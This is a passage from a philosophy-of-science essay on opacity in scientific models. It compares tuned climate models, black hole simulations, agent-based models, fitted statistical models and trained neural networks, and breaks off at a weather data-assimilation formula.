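A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into cells and uses the laws of fluid motion to calculate how air, water and heat move between them. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical width of a cell in a global model as 25 to 300 kilometres. Many clouds are far smaller than that, but they reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers have to include them. They do this with a parametrisation, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from quantities the model does calculate, such as the cell's average humidity and temperature.

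One widely used formula gives the share C of a cell that clouds cover:

C = 1 − √[(1 − H) / (1 − K)]

Here H is the average relative humidity of the cell, and K is the critical relative humidity, below which the formula gives no cloud. Cloud forms where the air is saturated, at a relative humidity of 1. A cell 100 kilometres wide can contain saturated patches even when its average humidity is below 1, so K has to be less than 1. If H is 0.8, the formula gives 30 per cent cloud cover when K is 0.59 and 23 per cent when K is 0.665.

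The makers of this formula knew what they wanted K to stand for, as Boge's first premise requires. But K summarises how humidity varies inside a cell of a particular size, so no instrument can measure it directly. Hourdin and colleagues note that theory and observation often constrain the values of such parameters only poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these parameters non-physical and adds that considerations outside mathematics and theory may determine them.

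### Tuning and errors that cancel

Modellers settle these uncertain values by tuning the model against selected observations. In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 centres that develop climate models, and 22 reported that they adjusted parameters in this way. Seventy per cent of the centres rated the net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere as decisive. It matters because an error of 1 watt per square metre typically changes a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds are the obvious thing to adjust because they cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, a figure that is uncertain by several watts.

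One parameter that climate modellers adjust is the speed at which ice crystals fall out of high clouds. Several climate models calculate this speed with the same formula and multiply it by an adjustable factor. When a modeller raises the factor, the crystals fall faster and the model has fewer ice clouds to reflect sunlight and trap heat. It therefore absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Hourdin and colleagues describe how modellers use the factor to bring both quantities close to the observed value of about 240 watts per square metre, give or take 4.

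A model can match observations for the wrong reason. Suppose its low clouds are slightly too bright and reflect 2 watts per square metre too much sunlight. Nobody has noticed the error in the clouds, but the model is losing energy and would cool by 1 to 3 degrees. The modeller lowers the fall-speed factor, which produces more ice cloud. In this invented example, the extra ice cloud reduces the absorbed sunlight by 1 watt and the lost heat by 3, a net gain of 2 watts that offsets the error.

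| | Absorbed sunlight (W/m²) | Heat lost to space (W/m²) | Balance (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, roughly | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Model before tuning | 238 | 240 | −2 |
| Model after tuning | 237 | 237 | 0 |

The tuned model has the right balance, and both flows are within the 4-watt margin. But its low clouds are now too bright and it has too much ice cloud, and it matches the observations because these two errors cancel. They may stop cancelling in a warmer climate, where low clouds and ice clouds could change by different amounts.

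Hourdin and colleagues report that some climate modellers avoid the word "calibration" for adjusting parameters, which they know also compensates, intentionally or not, for model deficiencies that are often unknown. In the example, the factor named for ice-crystal speed has come to include a correction for low clouds, and the modeller who chose its name and value does not know this.

There is evidence that tuned values depend on other parts of a model. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes how researchers tuned two versions of ICON-A, a model of the atmosphere, one with the traditional cloud cover scheme and the other with an equation discovered from data. For both, they used the same automatic search, which looks for settings that reduce errors. In the version with the new equation, the search lowered two parameters, the rate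 at which clouds at middle heights draw in surrounding air and the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. In the traditional version, it raised both. The real atmosphere does not change with the modeller's choice of formula, so at least one set of values must reflect something other than the processes the parameters are named after.

Tuning cannot make a model match every observation. It was hard to make the traditional version of ICON-A reproduce both the extensive cloud cover over the Southeast Pacific and the global energy balance, and Hourdin and colleagues mention errors in other models that no adjustment removes. If tuning could remove any error, we would learn almost nothing about a model's physics from its success. Climate models are far less flexible than that, because the equations of motion limit what adjusting a handful of cloud parameters can do.

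Some of the ignorance also comes from poor record-keeping. The international comparison of climate models known as CMIP5 did not require participants to document how they had tuned their models, and much of the knowledge belongs to a few people with long experience of a particular model. A scientist who only uses the model may therefore find it more opaque than they do, as Humphreys's definition allows. This matters because, as Hourdin and colleagues discuss, tuning can affect results as basic as climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. According to a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, most groups in its author's experience do not tune "precisely" to climate sensitivity or to the twentieth-century temperature trend, but the post also calls for more clarity about what they do, explicitly or implicitly. Better documentation would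 help with choices that modellers remember making, but it would not reveal compensating errors that nobody had noticed.

### Fictions and entrenchment

Modellers sometimes put things into a simulation that they know to be false. In the 1950s, one of the first global simulations of the atmosphere became unstable because of its numerical treatment, not its physics. The Arakawa operator, named after the meteorologist Akio Arakawa, solved this problem by conserving kinetic energy, although real air also loses kinetic energy as heat. So not every line of a simulation describes its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Eric Winsberg's observation that simulation results depend on mathematical and coding tricks, approximations, fictions and hardware as well as on theory. But the modellers who adopted the Arakawa operator knew what they were adding and why, so its falsity did not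 make the simulation's content unknown to them.

Such additions become harder to keep track of when other people build on them. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the parts of complex climate models become entrenched. Teams develop a model over decades and adjust each new part to work with the parts already there, so any one part becomes hard to judge by itself. Suppose a later researcher corrects the low clouds in the model from the table. The model now absorbs 239 watts and still loses 237, so it gains energy and becomes 1 to 3 degrees too warm. The improvement has made the output worse, and anyone who looks only at the output may reject it.

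Winsberg drew a more general conclusion in 2018, which Doboszewski and Elder adopt in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). He called climate models opaque to some degree because the people who make and use them do not always fully understand which features account for their successes and failures. Winsberg's account differs from Humphreys's because someone could check every step of the program and still not know which of its assumptions made the output agree with observations. It closely resembles Boge's what-opacity, except that it concerns features of the model rather than features of the data.

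Beisbart gives an example of how a modeller can know all the assumptions and still lack this understanding. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who knows the starting state and the equations, and has good evidence that the program solves them accurately enough, can say in outline why the model gave this number. But the scientist can't say how the number would change with a different cloud scheme, or what change would lower it to 0.32.

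Modellers could find out by running the model again, as climate scientists do, but this takes a lot of computing time. Beisbart mentions simulations of 400 years in steps of 30 minutes, or about seven million steps. Even a large set of runs may leave the question open. Collins and colleagues changed parameters of the Hadley Centre's model, including one for mixing in the ocean, and found that the changes had little effect on global warming or on how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. They left explaining why to the next stage of their work.

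### Simulations of the black hole Sagittarius A*

The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder look for this kind of opacity in simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which uses a network of radio telescopes around the world, published images of it in 2022. The images do not depend on simulations, but researchers need simulations to infer from them what the black hole and the surrounding gas are like. The simulations calculate the motion of hot, magnetised gas in strong gravity.

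Here, too, a simplified formula stands in for processes that the simulation does not calculate. The radiation comes from electrons, whereas the simulation treats the gas as a single fluid without a separate temperature for them. As *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. V* (2023) explains, the researchers therefore calculate how many times hotter the ions are than the electrons with a formula that, for the values they chose, reduces to

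R = (R_high × β² + 1) / (β² + 1)

where β is the pressure of the gas divided by the pressure of the magnetic field. Where the magnetic field dominates, β is close to 0 and the ions and electrons are about equally hot. Where the gas dominates, R approaches R_high, for which the researchers tried values from 1 to 160. They also tuned the amount of gas in each model until its average brightness at one radio frequency came within a few per cent of the observed value.

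They then checked the models against eleven observational constraints. Five came from the telescope's own data and concerned the size and shape of the source. Four came from other observations, such as measurements of its X-ray brightness, and two concerned how much the source varies over time. The standard models, called fiducial, all assumed, among other things, a particular distribution of electron energies and a ring of gas that turns in line with the black hole's spin or directly against it. None of them met all eleven constraints. Without the two constraints on variability, two fiducial models passed in all the simulation programs.

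The researchers also tried exploratory models, each of which changed at least one standard assumption. Some had different electron energies, and others had a tilted ring of gas or gas supplied by the winds of nearby stars. Six of these models met all the constraints at first, but the comparison was less strict than for the fiducial models because it used shorter stretches of simulated time. Their formula for estimating the sampling error gives about 18 per cent for 15,000 time units (each 20.4 seconds long) and about 32 per cent for 5,000. When they ran the six models for longer, each failed at least one constraint.

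Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failure of every model. If each of eleven independent constraints wrongly rejects a correct model 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 per cent. A correct model would usually have passed, provided that the observations were right and the runs were long enough. The researchers warn against reading much into any single model's result, but all of them failed.

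Doboszewski and Elder do not think this failure alone amounts to opacity. A model can be wrong in a way that everyone understands. If the swing in the oscillator simulation dies away too quickly, the programmer knows that γ is too large and which line to change. With Sagittarius A*, the collaboration thought the models were probably physically incomplete, but it was also possible that someone had measured a constraint wrongly, applied it wrongly, or compared it with a prediction that was poor for numerical reasons. The researchers could not settle this by testing one part at a time, because they test the simulations against properties of the black hole that they infer partly by using simulations. So they did not know what to change, or even whether to change the models. Doboszewski and Elder call this opacity in Winsberg's sense and point out that the analysis used no machine learning. They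 contrast it with M87*, the other black hole the telescope has imaged, for which researchers can point to a class of models that fits.

The objection that scientists have always faced this problem is partly right. They can rarely tell from a failed prediction which assumption is to blame, even when they have derived the prediction on paper, and two of the collaboration's four explanations concern the observations rather than the simulation's contents. The Sagittarius A* case also does not show that the physicists had no idea what their programs represented. They knew that the trouble lay mostly in the variability, and they could list effects that their models left out, such as electron cooling and slowly changing gas further out. If such effects together reduced the variability by 30 per cent, many of the more strongly magnetised models would agree with the data. But the case does show that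 researchers can know the name and purpose of every part of a simulation without knowing which part is responsible for its output, and this is more than an inability to follow a long calculation.

### Simple rules and patterns that nobody wrote down

In both the climate models and the black hole simulations, the difficulty comes from many interacting approximations. Very simple simulations can also be hard to understand. In an agent-based simulation, each individual follows its own local rules, and no equation governs the system as a whole. In Schelling's model of segregation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as its example, mild preferences separated the two colours as fully as strong ones did.

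The rules do not require segregation, and no line of the program refers to a segregated area. Suppose that every household wants at least a third of its neighbours to share its colour, and that the two colours alternate across a full board, as on a chessboard. A household in the middle has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and four of them share its colour. At the edge two out of five do, and in a corner one out of three. Every household is content and none moves, although the colours are thoroughly mixed. Segregation arises when households start in scattered positions and the discontented ones move, because each move also changes the neighbourhoods the household leaves and joins.

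Beisbart makes the same point with the Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules are easy to learn, but people find it very hard to understand how the patterns arise. He also imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may know the value of every variable at every step and still not understand which earlier values explain a later one, or what would have happened if one had been different.

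These cases are less of a problem for Boge than the climate models are. In Schelling's program the threshold stands for a preference, however surprising the result may be. A researcher can test whether the preference is responsible by lowering the threshold and running the program again. It remains uncertain whether the same thing happens in real cities. Some social scientists explain an observed pattern by generating a similar one in a simulation, but different rules might generate the same pattern. This uncertainty is about how the model relates to the world, not about what the model contains.

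### What a meaning assigned at the start is worth

Boge finds the literature on entrenchment troubling. He grants that repeated adjustment can lead scientists away from the original meaning of a model's parts, and that unrealistic assumptions can become so dominant that a simulation no longer explains anything. But when he and the physicist Christian Zeitnitz studied the simulations used at the Large Hadron Collider, they found that parts of the modelling process followed an almost linear order, despite the complexity of the whole. He also argues that scientists can in principle repair a simulation because its parts had a meaning from the start. They can trace how its partial models depend on one another, replace unrealistic assumptions when better computers allow it, and choose a method of discretisation that distorts less.

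The cases in this section support much of this reply. The ICON-A researchers could replace one formula for cloud cover with another because they knew which part of the program calculated it. The black hole researchers could try a tilted ring of gas for the same reason. The network trained on the oscillator had no part labelled "friction" that anyone could replace.

But the reply relies on what scientists can do in principle and often cannot do in practice. After the cloud formula in ICON-A was changed, the search moved other parameters in new directions, so the researchers could not replace one part and leave the meaning of the rest untouched. More importantly, assigning a meaning to a parameter does not ensure that its tuned value has that meaning. In the invented climate model, the fall-speed factor improves the match with observations because it offsets an error in the low clouds. Its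 makers never intended that correction, and the model's success may depend on it without anyone knowing. Boge says something close to this about networks.

He is right that the makers of a simulation form a concept of its target and write it into the program, although some of what they write is deliberately false. But he is wrong, at least about complex tuned simulations, that only the computation is opaque. Modellers may also not know what a parameter compensates for or which assumptions make the output right. So the claim that simulations have no counterpart to what-opacity is too strong.

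The meaning modellers assign at the start is still an advantage, however, because it gives them a hypothesis to check. Someone who suspects the fall-speed factor can compare the speeds it produces with measurements of real ice crystals. Speeds far outside the measured range would suggest that the factor is compensating for something else.

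## Whether training instead of design makes the difference

Boge's contrast between networks and simulations depends on the claim that training, not a designer, determines what a network models. But people design much of a trained network, and scientists fitted model parameters to data long before they trained networks.

### What people choose

For the oscillator network with 1,218 parameters, the researcher chose the inputs and outputs, the recordings, the architecture, the loss, the learning rate, how to draw the starting weights and when to stop training. In tasks such as sorting medical images, people also supply the labels. Nobody chose the oscillator network's final weights or the quantities that its 64 hidden units calculate.

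These choices limit what training can produce. If the researcher had supplied the position without the velocity, the network could not have determined which way the weight on the spring was moving, and training could not have corrected this. Design can also give a meaning to part of a network. Brantner and Tyranowski decided in advance what each sub-network of their structured network stood for, but not what the numbers inside it did.

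People also decide what counts as a good network, and this can determine which one they keep. Ratti mentions the F-beta measure, a score for classifiers that combines precision, P, with recall, R. Precision is the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Someone has to pick β. Suppose network A finds 60 per cent of tumours and 90 per cent of its alarms are correct, while network B finds 90 per cent of tumours but 60 per cent of its alarms are correct. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, which favours recall, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. With β = 0.5, the two scores are swapped. A hospital that fears missed tumours more than false alarms would therefore keep B.

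### Whether scientists stay in control

Humphreys was concerned with the choices that people no longer make. Instruments had already taken over some of the work of the senses, but he thought computational science displaces people much more radically, above all when the computer constructs its own representations. Scientists then have to translate what the computer does into the terms of their own discipline, and Humphreys thought they sometimes cannot do this because of representational opacity.

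In convolutional networks, which analyse images, training settles some of the choices that people used to make. The network moves a small table of numbers, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. Training sets the numbers in the filter, so it also determines what the network measures.

Ratti restates Humphreys's worry as a loss of "epistemic control". He adapts the idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some philosophers hold that a person can be present in a decision process without controlling it. Scientists control a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the method to respond to the standards their discipline accepts. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist can follow, by those standards, how the method arrives at its result. The polymerase chain reaction,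 a technique for copying DNA, meets both because a biologist can compare each stage with current benchmarks and explain how the final product came about.

A network that labels images as cancerous because of a stray marking violates the tracking condition, since its answers do not depend on anything an oncologist would accept as a reason. A network violates the tracing condition when changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, makes its performance drop sharply for reasons its makers find hard to follow.

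Ratti nevertheless thinks that Humphreys exaggerates. The internal representations are only one part of a machine learning project in science, and people can discuss and correct the rest. For example, they have to decide what makes a data set representative, and whether to measure computational economy by elapsed time, number of operations or passes through the data. They also have to settle conflicts between aims. If medical researchers include patients from a poorly served area, the data may represent the population better but contain more gaps.

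He does not conclude that control is complete. Large models are better at sorting tumours than at explaining them, so cancer biologists who adopt these models tend to prioritise classification. The method therefore influences the standards they apply to it.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines push people out of science, but a weaker one to Boge, who asks whether people know what the network learned. Choosing β settles whether the hospital keeps network A or B, but it does not reveal which properties of the images either network uses. In the case of the stray marking, people may have collected the images, supplied the labels and chosen the score, and still not know that the network relies on the marking, even though their own choice of images introduced it.

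### Older models that people fitted to data

If fitting made models opaque in Boge's sense, the problem would be much older than deep learning. In the late 1880s, the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger, and R is a constant, about 0.01097 per nanometre, whose value came from measurements. For n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Physicists could not explain why the formula worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr's model of the atom connected the whole numbers to the electron's energy levels.

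This is why Boge counts the formula among the c-instrumental models, which predict without explaining. But physicists always knew what its output depended on, because the formula contains only two whole numbers and a constant. They did not know the process in the atom behind the formula, and that ignorance is not what-opacity in Boge's sense.

A linear regression predicts a quantity Y by multiplying each input variable by a fitted weight and adding up the results:

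Y = b + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_dX_d

*Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024), by Ratti, Termine and Facchini, uses the example of a line relating cancer risk to age, whose slope shows that the risk rises with age. A deep network has no such slope because it does not calculate its answer as a weighted sum of the original variables. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the phenomenon. Researchers usually keep their models that way deliberately, and when they find an element without a meaning, they try to interpret it or remove it.

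Regression weights are not always easy to interpret, however. According to *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), a paper written for physicists, they have a physical meaning only under certain conditions. One difficulty arises when variables overlap. Suppose everyone in a study left school at 18, and the model includes both age and years since leaving school. Weights of 0.5 for age and 0 for years since school give the same predictions as weights of 1.5 and −1, once the constant b is adjusted. Both sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the sign of the weight for years since school means nothing.

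A regression that predicts a tumour's response to a drug from the activity of 5,000 genes is also too large to grasp as a whole, although anyone can look up the weight of a particular gene. Many genes are active together, so the difficulty with age and schooling recurs throughout the model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that people typically call a linear model truly interpretable only if few of its weights differ from zero.

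Kernel machines, which became popular in the 1990s, go a step further. They keep some or all of the training cases and judge a new case by its similarity to them. The "exclusive or" makes a simple example. Let the machine keep the four possible inputs, and give the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) the weight 1 and the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) the weight −1. Measure the similarity of two cases by e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. For the new input (1, 0), the sum is

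1 + e^(−2) − e^(−1) − e^(−1) ≈ 0.40

For (0, 0) the sum is about −0.40, so its sign gives the right answer. But the weights belong to stored cases, not to variables, and none corresponds to the rule that exactly one input must be on. A reader can work out the rule from four cases, but a biologist with several thousand stored tumour samples may have no idea which properties of the samples the answer depends on.

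An ensemble combines the answers of many models. In a random forest, the models are decision trees, each a series of questions such as whether a patient is over 60. A person can read any one tree but can hardly follow the combined vote of 500.

| Model | What each fitted number belongs to | What determines the quantities the model calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Rydberg formula | the whole formula | Rydberg's choice |
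| Linear regression | one named variable | the researcher's choice of variables |
| Kernel machine | one stored case | the researcher's choice of similarity measure |
| Random forest | one question or answer in one tree | the fitting, which selects among named variables |
| Deep network | one connection between units | training |

Assigned meaning is therefore lost in stages. It weakens in a regression with overlapping variables. In a kernel machine, the fitted numbers no longer correspond to variables. In a deep network, training also forms the intermediate quantities, each of which can mix all the inputs. This last stage is a real difference, but it isn't exclusive to deep learning, since in stacked ensembles one fitted model takes the outputs of others as its inputs. People can thus be ignorant of what a model learned even when it isn't a deep network, so Boge's claim that no other scientific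 model has a counterpart to what-opacity is too strong. His later claim, that it seems unique to AI systems, is safer if "AI" includes kernel machines and ensembles.

### Which property makes a network opaque

Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if an expert inspecting it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if the expert can't say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. He compares this with two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or to earlier patients with the same symptoms.

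To find out what causes each kind of opacity, Søgaard starts with models that everybody finds transparent. He uses small decision trees and small "naive Bayes" classifiers, which estimate a separate probability for each property of the input and multiply them. He then adds one typical property of deep networks at a time and checks whether the model has become opaque.

| Property added | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
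|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | no | no |
| Nonlinearity: the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality: parameters without a defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality: training on small batches of data in sequence | no | yes |

A naive Bayes classifier with a million probabilities is inference-opaque because nobody can keep that many factors in mind, but it is not training-opaque, since each probability is a simple statistic that anyone can recalculate from the data. Nonlinear functions can also be easy to understand, for example an income tax with a threshold.

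Incremental training can make even a network with only two parameters training-opaque if it learned from thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, because the order may have affected the result. Incremental training doesn't always have this effect. For example, one procedure builds decision trees step by step but always arrives at the same tree.

The result for instrumentality is the most damaging to Boge, who emphasises that weights have no meaning. Søgaard compares a hidden unit with the concept of mass, which combines volume and density, and argues that adding a few such compound variables doesn't make a small model hard to understand. If a unit combines too many inputs for people to grasp, he attributes the difficulty to size. He also proposes that no small model is inference-opaque.

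The comparison with mass is not quite fair, because physicists already know what mass is, while someone inspecting a network is not told what a hidden unit combines. Brantner and Tyranowski's general-purpose network had 72 parameters, yet few people could tell from them why it predicts that the swing will die away. Søgaard could answer that 72 interacting numbers are already too many to keep in mind. But in a regression with 72 well-separated variables, a reader can at least ask what each one contributes. A model probably becomes opaque at a much smaller size when its parameters have no meaning, even if that lack of meaning is not enough by itself to make it opaque.

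Søgaard considers whether the properties work together and replies that other methods combine several of them too. Random forests that learn from a stream of data are large, instrumental and incremental, yet researchers often regard random forests as transparent. He also doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Researchers commonly describe kernel machines and stacked ensembles as inference-opaque, so if what-opacity is unique, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, though he does not try to say how. Boge defines what-opacity as ignorance of the features that drive a model's success, and on that definition the difference is hard to find.

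### Training as a simulation run

Nobody knows what is in a trained network's weights, but the strongest argument against a new kind of opacity is that simulations leave researchers with the same sort of ignorance. Training is a computation that begins in a known state and follows a known update rule. In Schelling's model of segregation, researchers also know the starting positions and the rule for moving, yet they cannot foresee which areas will end up segregated or easily explain why.

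Stein and Raidl provide the basis for this argument, although they do not use it against Boge. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how a state changes over time. The state consists of all the weights, the starting weights are the initial conditions, the learning algorithm corresponds to the equations of motion, and the training data are the system's environment. They then examine whether training has three properties that make natural systems such as the weather hard to understand.

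A network with two weights in a row already has the most important of them. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b. Let the only training example be the input 1 with the correct answer 1, so that the loss is (ab − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent repeats two lines, both of which use the old values of a and b:

new a = a + 0.2 × (1 − ab) × b

new b = b + 0.2 × (1 − ab) × a

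Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task.

| Starting a | Starting b | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.09 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 | about −1 | about −1 |

A change of 0.02 in one starting weight reverses the sign of both final weights, and halfway between the two starting points the network learns nothing. Stein and Raidl call the general phenomenon sensitivity to weight initialisation, by which they mean mainly sensitivity to how researchers draw the starting weights. They cite an experiment by Glorot and Bengio in which the error of tanh networks on new data differed by up to 12 per cent between two ways of drawing the weights. In another, by He and colleagues, a network learned its task with one method but not with the other.

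The exact values can matter too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small changes to networks early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect faded rapidly as training went on. They measured divergence partly by how much the loss rises along the straight line between the final weights of two runs. In the two-weight example, the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, although it is 0 at both ends. Yet those two networks compute exactly the same function, so different weights do not always mean that networks learned different things.

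The second property is feedback. In the two update lines, the change in a depends on the current value of b, and vice versa. In a large network, every weight can influence the change in every other. Stein and Raidl think this may be one reason researchers have found no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop, and so rely on experiments and statistics, with the usual risk of results that others cannot reproduce.

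Finally, training is sensitive to the order of the data as well as their content. When Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles, its performance on new images depended on whether they first showed it squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and for how long. Small changes to the data can also have large effects. Koh and Liang reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images by making a change to a single training image that was too small for a person to see.

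Stein and Raidl emphasise that someone who has the algorithm, settings, data and code has a complete description of the training run. No climate scientist has such a description of the climate. But researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without calculating it and to bring about the behaviour they want. People who know the rules of the Game of Life also lack this ability.

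The comparison with simulation is convincing for the course of training. Boge could accept it, since he too regards how-opacity as continuous with the opacity of simulations. But Stein and Raidl distinguish the opacity of learning from "prediction opacity", which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished function encodes. They expect a better understanding of learning to help with this too, but they do not explain one kind of opacity by the other. Even a complete theory of gradient descent would not be enough to determine which patterns a particular data set contains.

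### What scientists do with the result

Boge's defenders can reply that researchers use the results of training and simulation differently. When Schelling's program finishes, the researcher compares the resulting pattern with a city, and knows the model's assumptions even if the pattern is surprising. The final state of a training run, however, is itself the model that researchers apply to new data and rely on for answers, so if they don't know what its weights encode, they don't know what their model assumes.

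The reply fits a widespread view of scientific representation, which *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* calls pragmatic representationalism. On this view, a model's users help determine the conditions under which it represents its target. The final weights of a training run would then represent something because scientists use them to reason about it, while a segregated chessboard that nobody uses this way would not. This gives the content of a trained network an importance that the final state of most simulations lacks.

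Scientists sometimes use the results of simulations as models. Black hole researchers, for example, draw conclusions about Sagittarius A* from simulated gas flows. Doboszewski and Elder argue that in some proposed uses of machine learning for black hole imaging, the additional problems come from the opacity and bias of such simulations, not from the opacity of the learning method. Tuning a simulation is a closer parallel to training. When an automatic search adjusted the cloud parameters of ICON-A, the search's final state became part of the model that the researchers then used. But they had already named each parameter and written the equations around it, whereas the final state of a training run supplies nearly all the content of a network.

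Søgaard points out that, because the starting weights are random, someone could in principle draw exactly the weights of a trained network without using any data, and the network would be just as inference-opaque. Someone could also type in the same weights by hand and know what each one does, as a reader of the "exclusive or" formula can. The weights are identical in all three cases, so training does not give them a special property that makes them hard to understand. Training lets people obtain a working model without anyone understanding it first, as does fitting a kernel machine. A simulation may be equally obscure to its present users if its author has retired and left no notes. But somebody once knew what most of its lines were for, and users can still get clues from its variable names and the order of its parts.

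## Weather forecasting by equations, by training and by both

The simulations and networks discussed so far mostly did different jobs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in opacity comes from the method or the job. Weather forecasters now use three methods for the same job, which is to calculate the state of the atmosphere up to ten or fifteen days ahead from its present state. They solve equations, run a trained network, or run an equation solver with a network inside it.

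### Solving the equations

A numerical forecast uses physical laws for motion, heat and moisture. One of its equations concerns the eastward speed of the air, u:

Du/Dt = fv − ∂Φ/∂x + F

Du/Dt is the rate at which a moving parcel of air gains eastward speed, v is its northward speed, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at the parcel's latitude. Φ is gravity times the height of the surface of equal pressure on which the parcel lies, and x is the distance eastward, so ∂Φ/∂x gives the force due to pressure.

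In the middle latitudes, the first two terms on the right nearly cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance, and they can use it to estimate the wind from the pressure field alone, as v ≈ (1/f) × ∂Φ/∂x. At 45 degrees north, where f is about 0.000103 per second, a pressure surface that rises 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres towards the east gives a wind from the south of about 9.5 metres per second.

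F stands for the effects of processes too small for the grid to resolve, such as the drag from turbulence. Parametrisations estimate these effects, and the equations for temperature and humidity have similar terms for processes such as condensation.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a numerical system of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Nobody can follow its arithmetic, so it is how-opaque. But a forecaster who wants to know why the wind rose somewhere can have the program print each term of the equation and see whether pressure, rotation or F was responsible. This is less informative when F is large, because the tuned parametrisations that produce F may contain corrections for errors elsewhere in the model.

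### Learning from past weather

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a Google DeepMind network that forecasts the weather without these equations. The network has 36.7 million weights. Its input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and its output is the state six hours from now. Each state consists of 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 pressure levels, for each of 1,038,240 points on the globe. Feeding the output back in until the network has run 40 times gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

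The researchers trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and tested it on weather from 2018 onwards. It had a lower error than HRES, then ECMWF's best single numerical forecast, on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets, each a quantity at a given height and lead time. Most of the targets on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere, to which the researchers had given the least weight in the training loss.

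Some of GraphCast's advantage over HRES comes from blurring. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain is equally likely to fall at A or at B. A forecast of 10 at A and 0 at B has a squared error of either 0 or 200, which averages 100. A forecast of 5 at both places always has an error of 50, even though that outcome will never happen. Training on squared error therefore favours smooth forecasts. When Lam and colleagues also blurred HRES's forecasts to give them the best possible scores, GraphCast still did better on 88.0 per cent of the targets, so blurring explains only a little of its lead.

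ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other experimental learned models in May 2026. It has run its own learned system, the AIFS, operationally since February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.1 in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. Like GraphCast, this version takes two states six hours apart and returns the next, but it uses 13 pressure levels and adds quantities such as soil moisture, cloud cover and sunlight reaching the ground. They trained it on ERA5 and then on recent analyses, the estimates of the current atmosphere from which the IFS starts its forecasts.

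They measured its skill partly with the anomaly correlation:

ACC = Σ f′a′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ a′²)

Here f′ is the difference between the forecast and what is normal for the place and season, and a′ is the same difference for the actual weather. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the limit of useful skill. For the northern hemisphere in 2023, a year outside the training data, the AIFS's medium-range forecasts for a given day were about as good as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later.

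A version that produces 51 forecasts at a time, to show the range of possible weather, became operational in July 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). Version 2 of both systems followed on 12 May 2026 and added forecasts of ocean waves (ECMWF, 2026). In tests against buoys and satellites, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that AIFS's error in medium-range wave height was about 10 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based wave system.

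### How equations enter through the data

ERA5 is not a record of raw measurements. To produce an analysis, meteorologists combine observations with a short numerical forecast. For a single temperature the calculation is

a = b + K(o − b), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

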